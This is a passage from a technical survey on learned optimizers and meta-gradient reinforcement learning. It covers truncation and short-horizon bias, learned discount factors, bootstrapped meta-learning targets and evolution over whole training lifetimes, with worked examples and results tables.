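Huang and colleagues meta-trained on four image-classification tasks (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers) with 8-by-8-pixel images. The network being trained had one hidden layer of 32 units. They applied ELO to Celo2 and to a version of the small per-weight optimizer widened from four to 32 units per layer, giving it about 2,400 parameters.

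They then trained two large image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, on ImageNet for 50,000 steps:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.88% | 74.16% |
| Small optimizer, standard meta-training | 65.36% | 31.77% |
| Small optimizer, curriculum and imitation | 72.25% | 67.46% |
| Small optimizer, ELO | 73.92% | 75.18% |
| Celo2, standard meta-training | 74.04% | 74.97% |
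| Celo2, ELO | 76.29% | 76.33% |

The largest gain was 43 percentage points of accuracy, for the small optimizer on ViT-B/16. However, a curriculum of runs up to 10,000 steps, combined with imitation of Adam, had already raised accuracy by 36 points without a resume buffer. On ResNet-50, the small optimizer still trailed AdamW after ELO. Celo2 improved by only one or two points, but it already worked well on 50,000-step runs.

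Celo2 with ELO slightly outperformed Muon on the GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters. On the 350-million-parameter model, it matched Muon and clearly beat AdamW, but Muon was ahead at 1.3 billion parameters.

The 124-million-parameter result is less independent than the others, because Huang and colleagues used that model's validation loss to choose the expert and the resume probability. ELO also made meta-training slower for the same number of outer steps. On one H100 GPU, the time rose from 3 hours 14 minutes to 4 hours 23 minutes for the small optimizer, and from 5 hours 11 minutes to 6 hours 25 minutes for Celo2. Huang and colleagues ran all of these evaluations themselves, and no other group appears to have replicated the results.

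### How much comes from the late steps?

Huang and colleagues tested the buffer and the expert separately, using the small optimizer. Meta-training with only the buffer became unstable, as it had in the workshop experiments. With only the expert, meta-training was stable, and the optimizer did much better on the GPT-2 model than after standard meta-training. Using both improved the optimizer further, mainly late in long runs.

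This suggests that late-step training helps but plays a secondary role. The expert accounts for a large part of the improvement without any resumed runs, so a longer horizon can't explain all of it. Huang and colleagues also report that ELO led the other methods within the first 2,000 steps, which standard meta-training covers too. Imitating AdamW or Muon can improve the update rule at every step.

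The comparison with standard meta-training also changes a third factor, the distribution of run lengths. Standard meta-training sampled run lengths log-uniformly, while ELO sampled the length of each run, before any resuming, uniformly from the same range. Uniform sampling alone raises the average from 634 to 1,050 steps and doubles the share of compute spent on the last 200 steps (see the table of run lengths). Separating the effects would require meta-training a standard optimizer with uniform sampling.

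Extending the horizon by resuming runs does not always help. When Huang and colleagues varied the resume probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the latest step reached in meta-training rose from 5,153 to 91,221. On a 10,000-step image-classification test, the lowest probability gave the best result, even though meta-training at that setting had covered only about half that many steps. On the GPT-2 model, which trained for about 19,000 steps, higher probabilities did better. The two tests differ in task as well as length, so they don't establish how the best setting depends on run length.

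Other changes can help a learned optimizer work for more steps without meta-training on late steps. Thérien and colleagues reached 25 times the meta-training length by changing how updates scale with network width, and Chen and colleagues' imitation experiment improved 10,000-step runs by training only on 100-step runs. So when a learned optimizer fails late in a run, that doesn't necessarily mean meta-training had to include those steps.

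## Truncated meta-gradients in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent can use meta-gradients to tune its own learning rule while it trains. Most such agents look only one or a few updates ahead, so they face the same conflict between quick and lasting progress that arises in learning-rate tuning. The agent's behaviour also determines what data it learns from next, a complication that image classifiers don't have.

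### Learning the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, a weighted sum of future rewards:

$$g_\gamma = R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A value function, also called a critic, estimates the average return from each state. Agents usually learn from short stretches of experience and use the critic's estimate in place of the rewards that would follow.

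Low discount factors often speed up early learning, but they can lead to policies that neglect later rewards. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent adjust $\gamma$ as it trained. Let $w$ be the agent's weights, $\pi_w$ its policy and $v_w$ its critic. After a stretch of experience $\tau$ that begins with action $A$ in state $S$, the policy part of the update is

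$$w' = w+\alpha\,\big(g_\gamma(\tau)-v_w(S)\big)\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(A|S).$$

This makes actions more likely if they did better than the critic predicted. (The full update also trains the critic and rewards randomness in the policy.) The outer loop then judges the new weights on a second stretch $\tau'$, using a fixed discount factor $\bar\gamma$. For one inner update, the meta-gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\gamma}=\Big[\big(g_{\bar\gamma}(\tau')-v_{w'}(S')\big)\nabla_w\log\pi_{w'}(A'|S')\Big]\cdot\Big[\alpha\,\frac{\partial g_\gamma(\tau)}{\partial\gamma}\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(A|S)\Big].$$

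The first bracket is the direction in which the new experience would move the weights. The second is the change that a slightly higher $\gamma$ would have made to the last update. If the two point the same way, the outer loop raises $\gamma$. Hypergradient descent has the same structure, with a product of two successive gradients.

An exact meta-gradient over several updates requires the recursion for $z_t$ used earlier for learning rates. Xu and colleagues replaced the matrix in this recursion with a single number $\mu$ between 0 and 1, which makes the influence of older updates fade. In their experiments on 57 Atari games, they set $\mu=0$, so the meta-gradient included only the effect of $\gamma$ on the latest update.

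This was enough to clearly improve scores. In episodes that began from positions in human play, the median score rose from 144% of human performance with a fixed discount of 0.99 to 233% with a learned one. With the fixed discount hand-tuned to 0.995, the median was 212%, and learning $\gamma$ with $\bar\gamma=0.995$ raised it to 268%. When episodes began with random periods of inaction instead, learning $\gamma$ gave a smaller gain over the hand-tuned discount, from 257% to 276%.

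### Two different horizons

The discount factor sets how far ahead in the environment rewards count. The discount weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps and 0.995 to about 200. The other horizon is the number of learning updates that the meta-gradient covers. In the Atari experiments, the outer score included rewards hundreds of steps away, but it was computed after a single update to the agent.

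Lengthening the reward horizon does not lengthen the update horizon, or vice versa. Xu and colleagues point out that the outer discount could span many episodes. The outer loop would then count distant rewards, but it would still miss any benefit that takes many updates to appear. The two horizons are easy to confuse because Xu and colleagues call policies with too low a discount "myopic", whereas *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019) calls a meta-gradient that looks past one update "non-myopic".

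Exploration shows the difference. Suppose that each episode is a single choice between a familiar method, which pays 1, and an unfamiliar one, which pays $s$. The agent's skill at the unfamiliar method determines $s$, which starts at 0 and approaches 3 with practice. The outer parameter $\varepsilon$ is the share of episodes in which the agent tries the unfamiliar method. At each update, practice closes part of the remaining gap:

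$$s\leftarrow s+0.1\,\varepsilon\,(3-s).$$

After $K$ updates, the average return $J_K$ and its derivative are

$$J_K = 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon s_K,\qquad s_K=3\big[1-(1-0.1\varepsilon)^K\big],$$
$$\frac{dJ_K}{d\varepsilon}=s_K-1+0.3K\varepsilon\,(1-0.1\varepsilon)^{K-1}.$$

For $K=1$ the derivative is $-1+0.6\varepsilon$, which is negative for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. A one-update outer loop therefore keeps lowering $\varepsilon$ until exploration stops. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, longer horizons give a different answer:

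| Updates looked past | Skill $s$ | Return | Meta-gradient | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.90 | −0.94 | Lowers it |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.93 | −0.44 | Lowers it |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.04 | Raises it |
| 50 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.10 | Raises it |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.09 | 2.01 | Raises it |

An agent that never explores earns 1 throughout, while one that always uses the unfamiliar method earns almost 3 after 100 updates. Each episode contains only one reward, so changing the discount factor could not have prevented the error.

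Leaving exploratory episodes out of the score would not fix the problem either. After one update the unfamiliar method yields only 0.03, so an agent that chooses whichever method yields more would stay with the familiar one, and the meta-gradient would be zero.

Lengthening the horizon later may also fail to undo the damage. Once $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.02, even the 100-update meta-gradient is negative, because the agent practices the new method too little to benefit from it within those updates.

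In an actor-critic agent like that of Xu and colleagues, the entropy coefficient, which is the weight on policy randomness, plays a similar role to $\varepsilon$. Raising it makes the updated policy more random, and the next batch of experience may show only the immediate loss of reward.

### Looking past more updates

In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) tested whether longer look-aheads help. They carried out $K$ updates from the agent's current weights with the outer parameters held fixed, and differentiated through all $K$. They then kept only the first update, so the agent followed the same kind of update for every $K$ and only the quality of its outer parameters could differ. The discarded updates require extra experience.

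Bonnet and colleagues' first test was a prediction task with ten states in a row. The states alternated between giving a reward of 0.1 and giving pure noise, and the outer loop learned a separate discount for each state. The best discounts cut out the noise and keep the signal. The researchers averaged 256 estimates of the meta-gradient at every step to isolate its direction from its noise. With this averaging, meta-gradients computed over 5 or 10 updates led to faster learning than those computed over one.

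They also measured the estimates against an averaged 40-update meta-gradient. As $K$ increased, the bias fell and the variance rose. The 40-update reference is short compared with a full training run, so this comparison measures only part of the short-horizon bias.

On the game Snake, where averaging so many estimates would be impractical, the noise mattered more. The agent steers a growing snake around a 12-by-12 grid and can collect at most 143 fruits. The outer loop tuned four settings, including the discount and the entropy coefficient:

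| Updates looked past | Final return (standard deviation over 3 seeds) | Meta-gradient noise, relative to one update |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 (3) | n/a |
| 1 | 85 (28) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 (15) | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 (7) | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 (9) | 23.5 |
| 1 to 3, mixed | 115 (2) | 1.7 |
| 1 to 5, mixed | 113 (12) | 2.6 |

Unrolling ten updates worked no better than unrolling one. Bonnet and colleagues attribute part of the extra noise in the longer unroll to the matrix products that make gradients explode over many updates.

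The mixed versions use a weighted average of the meta-gradients for every look-ahead up to the limit, with more weight on shorter ones. With a limit of three, the weights are about 47%, 32% and 21%. This cut the noise by more than half without lowering the return. However, the smaller differences in the table are uncertain because there were only three seeds and the one-update version had a wide spread.

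### When the policy chooses the data

In the exploration example, the formula for $s$ includes the effect of exploration on practice. A real agent has only a recorded batch of experience. Backpropagation treats that batch as fixed, so the gradient doesn't include the benefit of using an exploratory policy to collect useful data.

A sampling correction supplies the missing credit. As before, $z_j$ is the sensitivity of the weights at update $j$ to the outer parameters. Let $D_j$ be the batch that the agent collects with those weights. If $G$ is the return from a new stretch of experience $\tau$ after $t$ updates, the full meta-gradient is

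$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\underbrace{z_t\cdot\nabla_w\log p(\tau;w_t)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j<t}z_j\cdot\nabla_w\log p(D_j;w_j)}_{\text{sampling correction}}\Big)\,G\Big].$$

The direct term measures how $\theta$ changes the final policy through updates on the recorded data, while the correction measures how $\theta$ changes the probability of collecting those data. Most meta-gradient agents, including that of Xu and colleagues, omit the correction.

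In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) studied the consequences in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a noisy reward. Of the 30 arms, fewer than two on average had a mean reward above 0.01. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, so a lucky pull could make a worthless arm look good. The agent updated its policy 29 times, using ten pulls each time. The outer loop tuned one learning rate for the first eight updates and another for the remaining 21, to maximize the average return over the agent's lifetime.

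Without the correction, the outer loop moved the learning rates away from their best values even when it backpropagated through the whole lifetime. Adding the correction led it to the same optimum as a slow but unbiased method that changes each rate slightly and compares the returns. Removing truncation therefore does not remove all bias when the policy affects its own data.

Vuorio and colleagues studied truncation by estimating meta-gradients from randomly placed windows of different lengths, up to a full lifetime of 79 updates. They compared these estimates with the true meta-gradient at 25 points around the optimum. Bias generally fell as the windows grew, though not clearly with every increase in length. Without the correction, a longer window may sometimes have been worse.

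Variance grew quickly with both window length and the weight given to the correction. The full-lifetime, fully corrected estimate had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the uncorrected one-update estimate, partly because the one-update estimate was about ten times smaller than the true gradient. Evolution strategies had lower variance than the full correction in this test.

Larger inner batches make the correction noisier, although larger batches usually reduce noise in reinforcement learning. Every later return depends on the entire earlier batch, so the correction sums a term for each item in that batch. Larger outer batches still reduce the noise because they average over more lifetimes.

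Truncation also biases the correction. Each correction term multiplies the sensitivity $z_j$ by the effect of the weights on the data. A truncated calculation resets $z_j$ to zero at the start of the window, so it omits the earlier effect of $\theta$ on the weights. If the omitted part is large and has the opposite sign, the correction attributes the data to the wrong change in $\theta$. The calculation also leaves out batches from before the window and returns from after it. At some settings in the bandit problem, increasing the coefficient on the correction increased the total bias. Even so, the corrected estimates often led the outer loop to better learning rates.

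Vuorio and colleagues then used a 5-by-5 gridworld with two objects, worth 1 and −1. The rewards swapped every 6,400 steps, so a good agent had to start exploring again after each swap. The outer loop trained a small network that set the entropy coefficient from recent rewards, using windows of 8, 16, 32 or 64 updates. Window length had the largest effect on the outer loop's solution. The correction seemed to help with the shorter windows but made learning very slow with the longer ones. Evolution strategies learned quickly and then diverged. The experiment used three random seeds on one small environment, and Vuorio and colleagues caution that the results may not hold elsewhere.

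Truncation can be much less harmful. *DRILL* (2026) uses meta-gradients to train a world model, a learned simulation of the environment, to improve the policy trained with it. In a gridworld and a set of simulated robot tasks small enough for exact gradients, the measured error was consistent with shrinking by a constant factor with each extra step of backpropagation. The factors were 0.64 and 0.73, so less than 5% of the error would remain after ten steps at either rate. Truncation works when effects fade this quickly, but neither test involved a benefit that appears only after many updates.

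### Two definitions of the exact gradient

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) identifies two further sources of bias. The first, compositional bias, arises because the inner update uses a noisy sample, and the average result of many noisy updates generally differs from the result of one average update.

Suppose that the agent has a single weight, which starts at 0 and ideally should be 1. The inner gradient is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the outer parameter $\theta$ is the learning rate, and the outer loss is $(\theta g-1)^2$. With the average gradient of 1, the best learning rate is 1. With the noisy gradients that the agent really receives, the expected loss is

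$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2\theta-1)^2,$$

and the best rate is 0.5. If each update averages $m$ samples, the best rate is $m/(m+1)$, which is 0.91 for ten samples and 0.99 for a hundred.

The gap therefore shrinks roughly as $1/m$. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) argues informally that the same rate holds for a one-update method that learns an agent's starting weights, and that only changing the objective can remove the bias altogether. Liu and colleagues prove a looser upper bound, which falls as $1/\sqrt m$ and can grow exponentially with the number of inner updates.

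The second source of bias they identify is the Hessian, which enters any meta-gradient that covers more than one inner update. Standard differentiation software treats the sampled data as fixed, so it omits part of the Hessian of the expected return. A one-update meta-gradient for a discount factor contains no Hessian, so it avoids this problem. In small tabular tests, the uncorrected estimate matched the exact gradient about as well as a corrected one after one update, but much worse after five.

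Vuorio and colleagues reject this correction. They argue that an agent updates its weights with a sampled gradient, so ordinary backpropagation already gives the right Hessian for that update. Adding terms from the expected Hessian introduces bias, and in their bandit problem it drove the outer loop away from the optimum. They say the missing credit for data collection comes from the sampling correction instead.

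Liu and colleagues measure error against an exact gradient defined using average inner updates, while Vuorio and colleagues define it using the noisy updates that the agent makes. In the one-weight example, the best learning rate is 1 under the first definition and 0.5 under the second. With noisy updates, a rate of 0.5 gives half the expected loss of a rate of 1, so the second definition is the better target for that agent.

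Liu and colleagues accept that the sampled version is unbiased when the agent learns from samples, but they prefer average updates because the sampling correction is so noisy. Their choice has some practical support from Atari games, where correcting the Hessian substantially improved agents that looked three updates ahead. The higher scores are evidence that the corrected estimate is more useful, but they don't show which estimate has less bias.

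Neither definition solves the problem for an agent that trains only once. Such an agent cannot restart its run or observe future updates, so it cannot compute an unbiased gradient of its performance at the end of training. Liu and colleagues consider the best achievable estimate an open question. The bandit experiments avoid the problem because the outer loop can restart the agent as often as needed.

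### A critic with the wrong discount

The outer score can also be wrong at the moment when the outer loop measures it. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found such an error in agents that learn their discount factor. The outer loss should judge an action by its reward $r$ plus the value of the next state $s'$ under the fixed discount $\bar\gamma$. But the agent's only critic has learned values under its current discount $\gamma$, so the calculation becomes

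$$r+\bar\gamma\,V_{\bar\gamma}(s')\quad\longrightarrow\quad r+\bar\gamma\,V_{\gamma}(s').$$

Suppose that $\bar\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately, and action B gives a reward of 1.1 thirty steps later. With no discounting, B is better by 0.1. But the critic's value for the state after B is $0.95^{29}\times1.1$, or about 0.25, so the outer loss is much lower for A. Raising $\gamma$ would make the agent more likely to choose B, which would increase the outer loss, so the meta-gradient lowers $\gamma$ instead. The outer loss would be lower for B only if $\gamma$ exceeded about 0.997, and by then the agent would be about to choose B anyway.

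Bonnet and colleagues produced this failure in Discounting Chain, a toy environment where the first action has delayed effects. The learned discount started at 0.95 and could range from 0.9 to 1, while the outer discount was 1. The standard agent never raised its discount enough, and it settled on the short-sighted policy. A version with bootstrapped targets, which trains the outer loop to match a further-updated copy of the agent, failed the same way. When the outer loss used values computed with $\bar\gamma$, both versions learned a high discount and solved the task.

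The error is in the outer measurement, not in either horizon. The outer discount of 1 already gives full weight to delayed rewards. Looking past more updates would not help while $\gamma$ stayed at 0.95, because the outer loss would still score A at 1 and B at 0.25 after the hundredth update. Poor training of the critic can't explain the failure either, since the experiment used the environment's true values, calculated with the wrong discount. In the exploration example, by contrast, the return after one update is measured perfectly, but too early.

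Subtracting the average score in each batch, a common way to stabilize training, doesn't correct the error. In the example it would change the scores to about 0.38 for A and −0.38 for B, leaving them in the wrong order.

For environments where the true values are unknown, Bonnet and colleagues add a second output to the critic network and train it with $\bar\gamma$. They block the second output's gradients from the layers the two outputs share, so the original critic learns as before. A critic that takes the discount as an input, like Xu and colleagues' critic, could in principle supply both values. But it would have trained only on discounts the agent had already used, so its estimates at $\bar\gamma$ might be poor.

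On a 6-by-6 version of Snake, with a deliberately low initial discount of 0.8, the second output made the discount rise faster and sped up learning, though the standard agent also eventually reached the maximum return. The bias shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches $\bar\gamma$, so an agent can recover if the meta-gradient still increases $\gamma$ at the start, as it did in Snake but not in Discounting Chain.

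## Bootstrapped targets and learning rules scored over a whole lifetime

Backpropagating through more of an agent's updates takes more memory and adds noise. Two other methods let the outer loop account for later learning without backpropagating through more updates. The first trains the learning rule to bring the agent sooner to a point it would otherwise reach later. The second scores complete training runs and doesn't backpropagate through the updates at all.

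### Aiming at a later version of the learner

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, proposed the first method. The agent makes $K$ updates under the current outer parameters $\theta$, which brings its weights to $w^{(K)}(\theta)$. It then makes $L$ further updates. All but the last use the learned rule, and the last is an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$ on a fixed loss $\ell$:

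$$\tilde w = w^{(K+L-1)}-\alpha\nabla\ell\big(w^{(K+L-1)}\big).$$

The outer loop treats this end point as a constant target and changes $\theta$ so that the first $K$ updates end closer to it:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu\big(\tilde w,\,w^{(K)}(\theta)\big).$$

The distance $\mu$ can compare weights directly. For agents it usually compares policies, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

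Suppose $\mu$ is the squared distance between weights, and write $J=\partial w^{(K)}/\partial\theta$. The ordinary meta-gradient is $J^\top\nabla\ell(w^{(K)})$, and the bootstrapped one is $-2J^\top(\tilde w-w^{(K)})$. Both need backpropagation through only $K$ updates. Bootstrapping replaces the gradient of the loss at update $K$ with the weights' displacement over the next $L$ updates. For $L=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the two meta-gradients are identical. The calculation still omits how $\theta$ affects those later updates, and how a different $w^{(K)}$ would change the weights they produce.

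The two-direction bowl shows how much this can achieve. Take a run with a fixed learning rate of 0.3 that has reached step 50, with 200 steps left. A slightly higher rate for the rest of the run would lower the final loss. With $K=1$, and the same learning rate in the target's last step, the expected bootstrapped gradient is:

| Further updates $L$ | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Total | Effect on the rate |
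|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.106 | −0.004 | 0.101 | lowers it |
| 10 | 0.343 | −0.044 | 0.299 | lowers it |
| 50 | 0.353 | −0.206 | 0.147 | lowers it |
| 100 | 0.353 | −0.383 | −0.030 | raises it |
| 200 | 0.353 | −0.667 | −0.314 | raises it |

A more distant target, like a longer segment, mainly adds the slow progress in the shallow direction. The gradient has the right sign once $L$ reaches 91, even though backpropagation covers only one update.

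### What the guarantee covers

Flennerhag and colleagues prove that a bootstrapped update can improve the learner under certain conditions. The calculation must be free of noise, $\mu$ must be differentiable and convex with a minimum of zero, and the step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be small enough. The target must also lie in a suitable direction. With $g=\nabla\ell(w^{(K)})$, the target $\tilde w=w^{(K)}-\alpha JJ^\top g$ gives

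$$\ell\big(w^{(K)}(\theta_{\text{new}})\big)-\ell\big(w^{(K)}(\theta)\big)\approx-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\mu\big(\tilde w,w^{(K)}\big)<0.$$

An ordinary meta-gradient step would move the learner's weights in the direction $-JJ^\top g$. Infinitely many other targets also guarantee an improvement, and some improve the loss more.

However, the theorem guarantees a lower loss only after $K$ updates, not after $K+L$ updates or at the end of training. An ordinary meta-gradient improves the same short-horizon loss. In the bowl, the target with $L=100$ corrects the myopia by raising the learning rate, which makes the loss after the next step worse, so the guarantee doesn't cover this target. The evidence for using distant targets therefore comes from experiments.

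### Exploration in a changing gridworld

One of these experiments used a 5-by-5 gridworld much like the one in Vuorio and colleagues' later work, where a small network sets the entropy coefficient and the agent must explore again whenever the two objects swap values. In this experiment, the objects swap values every 100,000 steps and the agent updates every 16 steps, so it makes 6,250 updates between swaps.

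Over 50 random seeds, both kinds of meta-gradient could beat the best fixed coefficient, but the ordinary kind needed an entropy bonus in its outer score. Without it, the ordinary meta-gradient kept reducing exploration until the agent stopped adapting, and backpropagating through more updates did not help. The bootstrapped kind needed no bonus as long as $L$ was large enough. With $K=1$, the range of entropy coefficients collapsed at $L=1$ but stayed wide at $L=7$. Bootstrapping with $K=1$ and $L=7$ also beat an ordinary meta-gradient backpropagated through eight updates. Horizons that were too long prevented the agent from adapting efficiently.

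The more distant target required almost no extra computation in this experiment, because the agent carried on training and the outer loop built the target from its real later updates.

### How much of the Atari gain comes from the horizon?

On Atari, Flennerhag and colleagues started from an existing agent that uses meta-gradients to tune the settings of its own losses, looking one update ahead. They changed only the outer objective and trained on 57 games for 200 million frames each, with three seeds:

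| Outer objective | $L$ | Median score, relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-gradient | n/a | about 350% |
| Bootstrapped, matching policies | 1 | about 500% |
| Bootstrapped, matching policies and values | 1 | about 520% |
| Bootstrapped, matching policies and values | 4 | about 610% |

Most of the improvement came without a longer horizon. At $L=1$, the target uses the same data and the same gradient as the ordinary method. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 45% of the total gain to the target's optimizer, which rescales the gradient, about 25% to the choice of distance, and about 30% to the larger $L$. For $L=4$ they also tightened gradient clipping, because runs tended to crash.

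The benefit of a larger $L$ appears to be real. On the game Ms Pacman, scores rose with every increase in $L$. The extra replayed experience in the target can't explain the gain, because adding the same amount to the outer score at $L=1$ made results worse. Backpropagating through two updates instead of one also generally lowered scores. Bootstrapping ran about twice as fast as full backpropagation when both had a horizon of four updates and used the main network.

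Four updates is still a very short horizon. A full Atari run contains roughly 400,000 updates, based on the batch sizes Flennerhag and colleagues list.

### Can a target confirm its own mistakes?

The target comes from the same learner it is supposed to correct. If the learned rule is greedy, $L$ more updates under that rule may produce a greedier agent, and the outer loop would then train the rule to reach that agent faster.

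Flennerhag and colleagues produced a feedback loop of this kind in the gridworld by using the learned rule for every target update, including the last. A high entropy coefficient makes the target policy more random, and matching a more random policy requires an even higher coefficient. The coefficient rose to its maximum and performance collapsed. The policy explored too much, so a self-confirming target need not be greedy.

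Ending the target's updates with an ordinary gradient step prevented the collapse, because that step follows the reward rather than the learned rule. On Atari, each update also needed a new batch of replayed data, since reusing one batch let the target overfit. The last update needed some newly collected experience as well.

These measures tie the target to the rewards the agent receives, but they can't show what it would have received from actions it never tries. An experiment with a simpler agent illustrates this limit. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it acts at random. Since $\varepsilon$ affects only behaviour and does not appear in the update rule, ordinary meta-gradients can't readily tune it. Flennerhag and colleagues instead set the target to the action the agent would prefer after $L$ more updates, and adjusted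 $\varepsilon$ to make the current policy more likely to choose it.

With four possible actions, suppose that the preferred action changes over those $L$ updates in a share $q$ of states. Up to $q=\tfrac34$, the value of $\varepsilon$ that minimizes the average KL divergence is

$$\varepsilon^*=\tfrac43\,q.$$

The agent should act at random 20% of the time ($\varepsilon = 0.2$) if preferences are about to change in 15% of states, and never ($\varepsilon = 0$) if they are not about to change at all.

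This worked well in the gridworld, where the learned $\varepsilon$ clearly beat the best fixed value and larger $L$ helped. After a swap, the object the agent has been collecting starts to give a reward of −1, so the agent's preferences change without any exploration. But in the earlier example, the familiar method keeps giving a reward of 1. An agent that has stopped trying the unfamiliar method will still prefer the familiar one after any number of updates, so $q$ and $\varepsilon$ both stay at zero.

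One remedy is to build the target from information the learner did not have. Tack, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning*, do this for networks that each represent a single image, video or sound. The outer loop learns the networks' starting weights. Each network makes its first $K$ updates on a selected part of the data, such as a quarter of an image's pixels, and the target updates use all of it. The outer score also includes the ordinary loss on the full data. An agent would similarly need experience of untried actions, which its own policy does not collect.

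### Evolution over complete lifetimes

In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) avoid the target problem by training each agent to the end and scoring the result. They use evolution strategies to improve the learning rule. Here $K=H=T$, so the method has neither truncation bias nor short-horizon bias relative to the chosen lifetime.

Jackson and colleagues applied this to Learned Policy Gradient, a rule that Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. In this rule, a recurrent network takes in a stretch of experience and outputs targets for the agent's policy and for a vector of predictions, whose meaning the outer loop also learns. Jackson and colleagues gave the network two more inputs, the fraction of training completed, $n/N$, and the logarithm of the total length, $\log N$,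 where $n$ and $N$ count interactions with the environment.

They tested each pair of opposite perturbations on the same random task and recorded only which gave the higher final return. This stops tasks with large rewards from dominating. It also changes the objective slightly, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

The comparison rule was also meta-trained by evolution over whole lifetimes but lacked the two new inputs, so the inputs alone account for the difference in results. On gridworlds not used in meta-training, the rule with the inputs gave a higher final return at every training length. On one task with sparse rewards, it reached the best performance in an eighth of the steps. On a task with dense rewards, it kept improving after the comparison rule had levelled off. Adding a conventional learning-rate schedule to the comparison rule made no significant difference.

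The learned schedules resemble those that engineers design by hand. In longer runs, the agent's policy stayed random for longer and its updates were smaller. At any given step, an agent with a longer run usually did worse than one with a shorter run, and a short-horizon score would have penalized it for this, but it finished with a higher return.

Jackson and colleagues also added $n/N$ to a second rule, Learned Policy Optimisation, which learns how strongly to limit each change in the policy. They meta-trained it on one game, a simplified Space Invaders. Early in training, the rule put no limit on increases in the probability of actions that had turned out well, but partly reversed large decreases for those that had turned out badly. By the end of training it did the opposite, and it had also gone from encouraging randomness to discouraging it.

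This second rule beat PPO, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on a wide range of other games and simulated robot tasks, though it often pulled ahead only near the end of training. These tests used three seeds.

### Why a clock did not help the meta-gradient

To compare the two outer methods, Jackson and colleagues trained the first rule again with the same two inputs but with truncated meta-gradients. This version gave a lower return at every training length. The size of its updates changed with $n/N$, but the schedule was almost the same for every $N$.

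Truncation would produce this pattern. Suppose two agents are in the same state, but one has 1,000 updates left and the other has 100,000. An outer loop that scores only the next few updates applies the same standard to both, so meta-training doesn't push the rule to respond to $N$. The fraction $n/N$ is still useful because it roughly indicates the agent's state. Information about the remaining time can improve long-run learning only if the outer score includes the long run.

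However, the experiment does not isolate truncation. Evolution also smooths the objective and, in this version, counts only wins and losses. Running evolution on short segments, or using persistent evolution strategies, would separate these effects. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a severe lack of such comparisons before their own study, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

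### DiscoRL and the cost of a lifetime

The largest recent effort returned to meta-gradients. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a learning rule published in *Nature*. A network defines the loss that trains both an agent's policy and a set of predictions with no meaning fixed in advance. Many agents, each in its own environment, share this network, and the outer loop improves it using meta-gradients based on the agents' estimated performance. To make these gradients practical to compute, the program saves memory in much the same way as REPLAY.

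One argument for this choice is that it takes less compute. *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure with smaller agents, gives DiscoRL's training budgets as 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps per lifetime. Disco57, the version discovered on 57 Atari games, reached its best rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. Each game's share is enough for 30 of the shortest lifetimes or three of the longest. Jackson and colleagues ran 512 lifetimes in parallel. Even with DiscoRL's shortest budget, a single outer update using that many lifetimes would take 10 billion steps, about 30% of Disco57's total.

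DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including environments not used to discover it. A second version, Disco103, learned from a wider set of 103 environments. Oh and colleagues report that the rule also works for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than those used in discovery. More data means longer training, so unlike many learned optimizers, the rule does not fail soon after training exceeds the length used in discovery.

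This is good evidence of robustness, but weaker evidence about myopia. A rule can beat hand-designed algorithms and still be greedier than the best rule for the same run. Testing for this would require comparing the rule with a similar one that the outer loop scored over longer periods. The learned predictions don't settle the question either, because they pick up upcoming events such as large rewards, which concern the reward horizon and not the update horizon.

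Later experiments tested the rule on tasks that change during training. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses Catch, a small game about catching a falling object, and either reverses the effect of the agent's actions or moves the reward partway through training. It compares the full rule with a version without its auxiliary component, over 18 seeds. On an 8-by-8 grid, the reduced version adapted faster. Its average normalized score after the change was 0.06 higher with reversed actions and 0.13 higher with a moved reward, though its final scores were no better.

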